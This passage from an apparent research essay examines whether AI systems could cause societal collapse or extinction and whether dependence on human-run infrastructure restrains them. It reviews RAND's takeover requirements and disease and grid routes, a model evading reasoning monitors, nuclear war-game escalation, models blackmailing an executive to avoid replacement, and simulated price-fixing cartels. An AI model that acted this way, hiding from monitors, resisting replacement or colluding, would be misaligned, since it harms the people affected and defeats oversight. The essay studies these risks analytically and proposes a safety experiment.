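- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of them would fail. None of its extinction scenarios could happen by accident.

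The last requirement means that dependence on people limits what an AI can do, as well as what it has reason to do. Once a pandemic had killed enough workers, the infrastructure AI runs on "would almost certainly shut down", according to the RAND report quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). The AI would stop running before it could hunt for the survivors. Today's dependence therefore offers some protection against extinction even from an AI that infrastructure deterrence doesn't restrain because it doesn't care about its own survival.

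Dependence on human-run infrastructure offers no such protection against collapse. The same AI could start the pandemic, lose its power a few weeks later and still leave a few billion people without working industry. RAND's argument does not require the AI to be running by then. Until AI systems can look after themselves, the worst that a suicidal system could do alone is therefore probably closer to collapse than to extinction.

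The Sociable's account of the climate route lists only three requirements: making the gases, hiding the work and wanting extinction. It omits a fourth, surviving without people, perhaps because the gases would go on warming the planet after the AI had shut down. Vermeer says all four are necessary, since an AI would have to take further steps as society fell apart. If he is wrong about this route, dependence on people wouldn't block it, although the decades of open industrial work still might.

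The RAND report notes that a small population of survivors would also be less able to withstand the next natural disaster, and that an attacker could combine methods, such as releasing a pathogen and aiming nuclear weapons at the places that escaped it. Each added method makes the attack more thorough, but it also requires the AI to control more systems and deceive more people.

A comment on Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that an AI that had already gained lasting control wouldn't need to hurry. It could order some people to kill others, or get a small group to build weapons under a false pretext, and take as long as it liked. This seems right, and it makes the fact that people are scattered less reassuring. But an AI with that much control and time could also build its own power plants and robots first. In that case, its dependence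 on human-run infrastructure would still have deterred it until it had replacements.

RAND's conclusion that nobody could cause extinction by accident also doesn't cover collapse. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that an AI can do lasting damage with a single brief action, without a hostile goal or skill at long-term planning, and that an organisation can cause a disaster even when every part of it behaves reasonably. Their paper is a framework for asking such questions and offers no evidence that any particular accident would be bad enough to cause collapse. The two works are compatible because an accident would have to do much less damage to stop industry than to kill everyone.

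### Disease and the need for hands

A single AI might do the most damage with the fewest machines by engineering a disease, the route that most worries Noah Smith. A virus spreads by itself, so the attacker doesn't need to be present in every country or defeat a thousand separate security teams. The virus could also be far less lethal than RAND's hypothetical pathogen and still cause power cuts, because the people who run the grid would stay home to avoid infection, though nobody knows how lethal it would have to be.

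The difficulty is that someone has to do the laboratory work. The best test of how much AI helps with this is a randomised trial by Hong and co-authors. In it, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks relevant to making viruses. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others.

The AI clearly didn't give beginners the skills of virologists. But we can't conclude from the trial that it had no effect, because so few people finished. The percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other. If two more people had succeeded with AI, the AI would have looked helpful.

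The models in that trial are now more than a year old, and no comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared. The trial also tested novices asking a chatbot for advice, which is the main worry about terrorism but not the case that matters here. An AI acting for itself could hire trained people, split the work among several companies and give each an innocent explanation. It would still need helpers who didn't ask too many questions, or laboratory robots far more capable than today's.

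AISI's latest work is on the specialised AI tools that biologists use. In October 2026, it reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, but that further training might undo it. This could affect how many people and AI systems have access to such tools, but an AI system would still need someone to do the physical work.

Whether an AI could recruit and deceive enough people is uncertain. The Mythos agent that invented several people to pressure a software maintainer failed because the maintainer refused. The evidence on hiding is more worrying. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its visible reasoning, which monitors check for misconduct. When testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's internal monitors, it sometimes succeeded on sabotage tasks. OpenAI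 hasn't found Astra doing this often without being told to, and hiding from a software monitor is easier than hiding a laboratory. But an AI that could both deceive enough people and hide its activities would meet much of RAND's third requirement.

### Counting systems and helpers

The table gives rough estimates of what each route would require if no other AI or government stopped the attempt. Nobody has tested these estimates, and the entries for collapse are the least certain.

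| Route | Worst plausible result | AI systems needed | Human help needed | Possible by accident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty software update | Regional outage, perhaps collapse | One | None beyond normal use | Yes |
| Cyberattack on power grids | Regional outage, perhaps collapse | One with many copies | Little, if it can get in | Outage yes, collapse unclear |
| Nuclear war | Collapse | One, or several that misread each other | Leaders or officers whom it deceives | Yes |
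| Engineered disease | Collapse, perhaps extinction | One | Laboratory workers or very good robots | Extinction no, collapse unclear |
| Powerful greenhouse gases | Extinction | One to coordinate | Whole factories for years or decades | No |

No route to catastrophe clearly requires two AI systems with different goals to cooperate. When an AI lacks something it needs, that is usually people, robots or access, and a second AI would help only if it brought some of these. The protection described at the start of this section, that three systems would all have to be willing, therefore seems unlikely to hold. An AI might instead need thirty human helpers, and one reluctant laboratory worker or officer could stop it.

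Nuclear war is a partial exception. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a conflict could escalate through the interaction of automated systems on both sides, hurried leaders and incomplete information. Several AIs might then be involved in a war that none of them intended, even if all of them were restrained in the usual sense. For example, a system that never attacks anyone could still raise a false alarm that a general has too little time to check.

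The number of systems needed to cause a catastrophe also depends on decisions that people haven't made yet. Sienicki and Sienicki note that identical models can pose different risks when one works in isolation and another has permission to act. A model that only answers questions depends on people to carry out its plans. If a hundred power companies put the same model in charge of their control rooms, it could act without having to break in or persuade anyone.

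## Whether threats and rivalry change what AI systems do

An AI system that could cause a catastrophe might still choose not to. The theory of desperation and first strikes predicts that it would be less likely to hold back if it faced a deadline, expected its developer to replace it or feared a rival. Researchers have put AI models in each of these positions, but only in war games, office role-plays and simulated markets. No model's choice in these tests determined whether its own electricity stayed on.

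### Nuclear crises with and without a deadline

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced their intentions and then simultaneously chose one of 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. They were free to lie in their announcements.

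In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller one aimed at military targets. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which lasted 40 turns without either side going beyond a nuclear warning. Eight of the 30 options involved giving ground, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing badly. In an earlier war game, which Stanford HAI summarises, all five of the older models tested also escalated in some form.

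However, only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and only once. It did so on the fourth turn of a game in which both sides had read in their briefing that whoever struck first would probably survive. When Claude played Gemini with the same briefing, Claude distrusted the briefing because the intelligence behind it had significant gaps. Claude opened by returning its forces to their starting positions, and Gemini backed off too. Claude then escalated gradually and won.

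Nine of the games had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. Whoever held more territory at the deadline won, but half of these twelve games ended in an outright win well before then. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight of its deadline games. On the last turn of a contest over mineral rights, it was behind and would have no chance to recover. It wrote that a nuclear strike was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", and launched one. A desperate system would be expected to do this, since it had nothing to gain by waiting.

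The other two models hardly changed. On Payne's scale, where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, the average severity of Claude's actions went from 187 to 198 under a deadline and Gemini's from 183 to 180, while that of GPT-5.2, the only model that had been restrained without a deadline, rose from 78 to 200. Payne can't be sure that the deadline caused the change, because the two sets of games used different scenarios. One of the deadline briefings said that defeat would destroy the player's regime and that "all options must be considered".

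Opponents rarely backed down after a nuclear threat or strike. In 268 cases, they took a milder action on the next turn only 25% of the time. After the actual use of a nuclear weapon, this fell to 18%, or 14% by a narrower count. We can't tell whether nuclear threats made opponents more or less likely to ease off without knowing how often they did so after ordinary moves. The result is also weak evidence about infrastructure deterrence, because a model that defies an enemy's threats might still heed its own forecast of a power failure.

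The rules of the game pushed players toward escalation. The side that took the more severe action gained territory, so a player that stayed restrained against an aggressive one would eventually lose. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticises another rule. Each nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe, and accidents never made an action milder. Two of the three all-out wars happened because an accident escalated a less severe action that GPT-5.2 had chosen. The post also notes that the 95% figure counts games, not moves. Even the most aggressive model used nuclear weapons in at most 11% of its moves.

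### Losing, level or winning

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, changes how desperate the player is and leaves almost everything else alone. A model advises Alpha, which has nuclear weapons, in the last round of a board game against Beta, which has none. The first nine rounds are fixed. The only difference is how much of a disputed resource each side holds. Launching destroys Beta and wins the game, and nobody can retaliate. Touchent put each position to nine models 30 times in English, with these results:

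| Model | Launches when losing | Launches when level | Launches when winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| Five other models | 93–100% | 83–100% | 79–100% |

Desperation had the clearest effect on Opus, which launched in none of the 60 runs when it was level or winning but in 27 of 30 when it was losing. Someone who had tested it only when it was level or winning would have thought it was safe. Five of the models launched so often in every position that desperation could not raise their rates much, and Haiku launched more often when level than when losing.

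Models that held back don't seem to have done so out of self-interest, since a launch carried no risk. Sonnet's reasoning sometimes mentioned civilians or ethics, although the prompt didn't. When Sonnet was winning, it launched in 1 of the 13 runs where it used such words and 11 of the 17 where it didn't. This kind of restraint could protect people from an AI that no longer needed them, but it was fragile. Telling Sonnet to write all its analysis in English raised its launch rate when winning from 40% to 93%. When Opus was losing, it launched in 43% of runs with a Japanese prompt, instead of 90%.

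A launch in this game is weak evidence of what a model would do in a war. The prompt said that Alpha's leadership expected to win, and launching was always the best move. Touchent presented the scenario as a board game because some models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, and those refusals are a sign of restraint.

Models also look much more cautious when the question resembles real policy. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 76 crisis scenarios involving real countries, with five possible responses. The models chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of their answers and to threaten their use in 8–22%, depending on the model. Three models chose nuclear options more often when added sentences said that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. The increase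 was 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. These sentences always appeared together, so the mention of a strike may have mattered as much as the threat to the country's survival.

The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For another 24%, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A company running many copies of such a model could therefore get both nuclear and non-nuclear choices from identical instructions.

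All three studies included GPT-5.2. It used nuclear weapons in all of Payne's deadline games and launched in all of Touchent's English runs, even when it was winning, but it almost never chose nuclear use in the policy scenarios. Its restraint evidently depends heavily on how the question is set up.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that whether AI players escalate depends on their goal. In their war game, AI players who set their own aims avoided war, even when one side was given new tactical nuclear weapons. But when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players began using nuclear weapons. League and Dawson don't claim to have found the cause, because they ran each version only a few times and also let the players make any move they liked instead of choosing from a list.

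Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that models escalate because of the text they were trained on. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and far fewer books explain how to accept a defeat. The training text and the model's goal could both be partly responsible. If the goal is responsible, any AI with a fixed objective might take similar risks with a power grid. If the training text is responsible, the behaviour might not carry over to power grids, because there is much less strategic writing about wrecking the grid you run on.

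### Threats of replacement

In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models from several companies in simulated office jobs. In the best-known test, a model that manages a company's email learns that an executive will replace it that afternoon and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

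In that version, the executive's plans also conflicted with the goal the model had been given, so Anthropic tested the two pressures separately. Models still resorted to blackmail when the emails said that the replacement would share their goals. In another test, models faced no threat of replacement, but the company's new direction conflicted with their goal, and they sometimes leaked confidential documents to a competitor. With neither pressure, the blackmail almost disappeared.

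The simple model of attacking or waiting doesn't explain well why some AI systems resorted to blackmail even when their successors shared their goals. Under that model, with the numbers used earlier, an AI would hold back if its successor would achieve even a tenth of what it could achieve itself. These systems may have valued staying in use for its own sake, or not believed the emails. They may also have been acting out the role the story seemed to suggest, since stories that mention an affair and a deadline usually do so for a reason.

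There is some evidence for the last explanation. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real, but in under 7% of those where it said it was a test. The model could behave worse when it thinks the stakes are real, or the more convincing runs may have given it more reason to act. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such case in real use, in a passage reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). The passage also notes that the threat in the blackmail tests was always imminent, so the tests can't show whether a model would act against a more distant one.

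Later models do much better. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, hardly ever misbehaved in these tests. But the model was good at recognising tests, and it misbehaved somewhat more when researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to this recognition. The blackmail scenario has also been public since 2025, so newer models may have learned the expected response from their training data. A good score on a well-known test is therefore weaker evidence than it was when the test was new.

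Blackmail is also a fairly mild response in terms of infrastructure deterrence, because it requires a living victim. In Anthropic's harshest test, models could leave the executive to die, and many did. But he wasn't keeping their servers running, and one man's death wouldn't have put the power supply at risk.

### One greedy user of a shared resource

GovSim, a simulation introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024), is a closer analogy to rival AIs on one power grid, because a greedy agent can ruin itself along with everyone else. Five agents, all copies of the same model, live off a shared resource such as a lake full of fish. Each month they decide how much to take and can then discuss it. The lake holds at most 100 tons, and whatever the agents leave doubles by the next month, up to that limit. If they start with a full lake and each take 10 tons a month, they can continue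 indefinitely.

Most models emptied the lake, and even the best sustained the resource in fewer than 54% of runs. The agents did better when a prompt pointed out that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than the sustainable amount. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) explains that this prompt was meant for agents that couldn't predict the long-term results of their actions. Their overuse therefore seems to have come more from poor foresight than from indifference. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may need less help with this kind of reasoning.

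Piatti and co-authors also added a greedy newcomer to a group that had learned to share. This made the agents' shares more unequal and sometimes destroyed the resource. Suppose the newcomer takes 30 tons of fish and the other four take 10 each. That leaves 30 of the lake's 100 tons, which grow to 60 by the next month. If all five then try to take the same amounts again, 70 tons in total, they empty the lake. The four could prevent this by taking only 5 tons each from the start, but they would give up half their catch to support the newcomer. If the newcomer took more than 50 tons, the lake wouldn't refill even if the four took nothing.

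Later work partly supports the worry about a single bad member. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (2025) reports that groups of cooperative agents lasted all 12 rounds of a similar game, while uncooperative behaviour could cause a collapse within one to seven rounds. But the reproducibility study mixed different models and found that stronger ones could lead weaker ones to behave more sustainably. Good examples seem to help when the weaker agent is merely short-sighted, but would probably do less with an agent that has a greedy goal.

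Sanctions have mixed results too. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents chose between a group without sanctions and one whose members could pay to punish or reward each other. Some ordinary chat models built up a high level of cooperation, but OpenAI's o1 models often left the contributions to others, even though they reason at length before they answer. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) cites work by other researchers who tried reputations and elected leaders. On a power grid, all of these methods would come too late if the first offence caused a lasting collapse.

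### Competing for customers

Training a model to compete can change its behaviour before it meets a rival. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimised models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. In elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, and on social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

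These are relative increases, so the largest may have started from a small base. If 1% of posts originally contained disinformation, a 188.6% increase would bring that to just under 3%. Misleading an audience is also very different from endangering a power grid. But the result suggests how a company could weaken a model's restraint without deciding to, just by repeatedly choosing whichever version won more customers.

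Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, has models compete with each other. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the company's basic test, in which one model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location. According to Futurism, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel there to fix prices.

Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) covers a newer contest in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email each other under false names. They began coordinating their prices. Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 finished with the most money, an average of $11,182. Sol's behaviour is a small example of Fearon's problem of unenforceable promises. AIs that promised each other not to tamper with a shared grid might face the same problem.

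Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* says that models misbehave more when they compete in the Arena than when they run a business alone. This may be because a model with competitors has more parties to deceive and more deals to break, rather than because rivalry makes it less honest. The same article says the models knew they were in a simulation, so some may have treated cheating as part of the game.

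### A direct test

Games like these can show that a model's restraint depends on its situation, and one example is enough to prove it. Opus 4.6 looked entirely safe until it was losing. The games are much less useful for estimating how often an AI would risk its own infrastructure, because losing a war game has no real consequences for the model, and the person who writes the prompt usually supplies the goal, the deadline and the temptation. The agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't role-playing, but nothing they needed was at stake either.

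League and Dawson propose a way to find out why models escalate. They would run a fixed version of a model through the same scenario a few hundred times, varying whether it picks from a list of moves or can make any move, and whether it is given a goal or chooses its own. A test of infrastructure deterrence could use the same approach and vary whether the AI needs people.

For example, in a sealed simulation, an agent could run a business on servers in a small town. One winter, it gets the chance to win a very profitable contract by diverting the town's electricity for a month. In half the runs, technicians who live in the town maintain the servers, which will fail within two weeks if the technicians can't work. In the other half, robots maintain them. The profit and the harm to the town are the same in both, so any difference in how often the agent takes the contract should come from its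 dependence on people.

The researchers would have to make the loss as real as they safely could. If the servers failed, they would end the run and delete the agent's notes. The agent should have seen a few short outages beforehand so that it had reason to believe this would happen. It should also be free to choose any action, including asking the town for permission or turning down the contract.

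Suppose the agent takes the contract in 10% of runs with robots and 5% with technicians. Dependence would then have halved the harm. Researchers would need about 430 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. They could then repeat both kinds of run after telling the agent that a model with different goals will replace it in ten days, before the servers could fail. If the agent then took the contract in 10% of both kinds of run, the threat of replacement would have cancelled the effect of dependence. Confirming this would take about 1,000 runs for each of the four combinations. Another set of runs could add a rival that might take the contract first.

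A model with good safety training might refuse in every run because of that training, so its refusals would not show whether dependence restrains it. The researchers might therefore need to test a version without that training, which is a good reason to keep the simulation isolated. They would also have to check whether the agent recognised that it was being tested, and whether the results changed when it didn't.

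They could learn why dependence failed to restrain the agent by asking separate copies of it what would happen to the servers if the town lost power. If the copies wrongly expected the servers to keep running, the agent was probably reckless, and better information might restrain it. If the copies correctly predicted that the servers would fail and the agent took the contract anyway, telling it more about the power supply probably wouldn't help.
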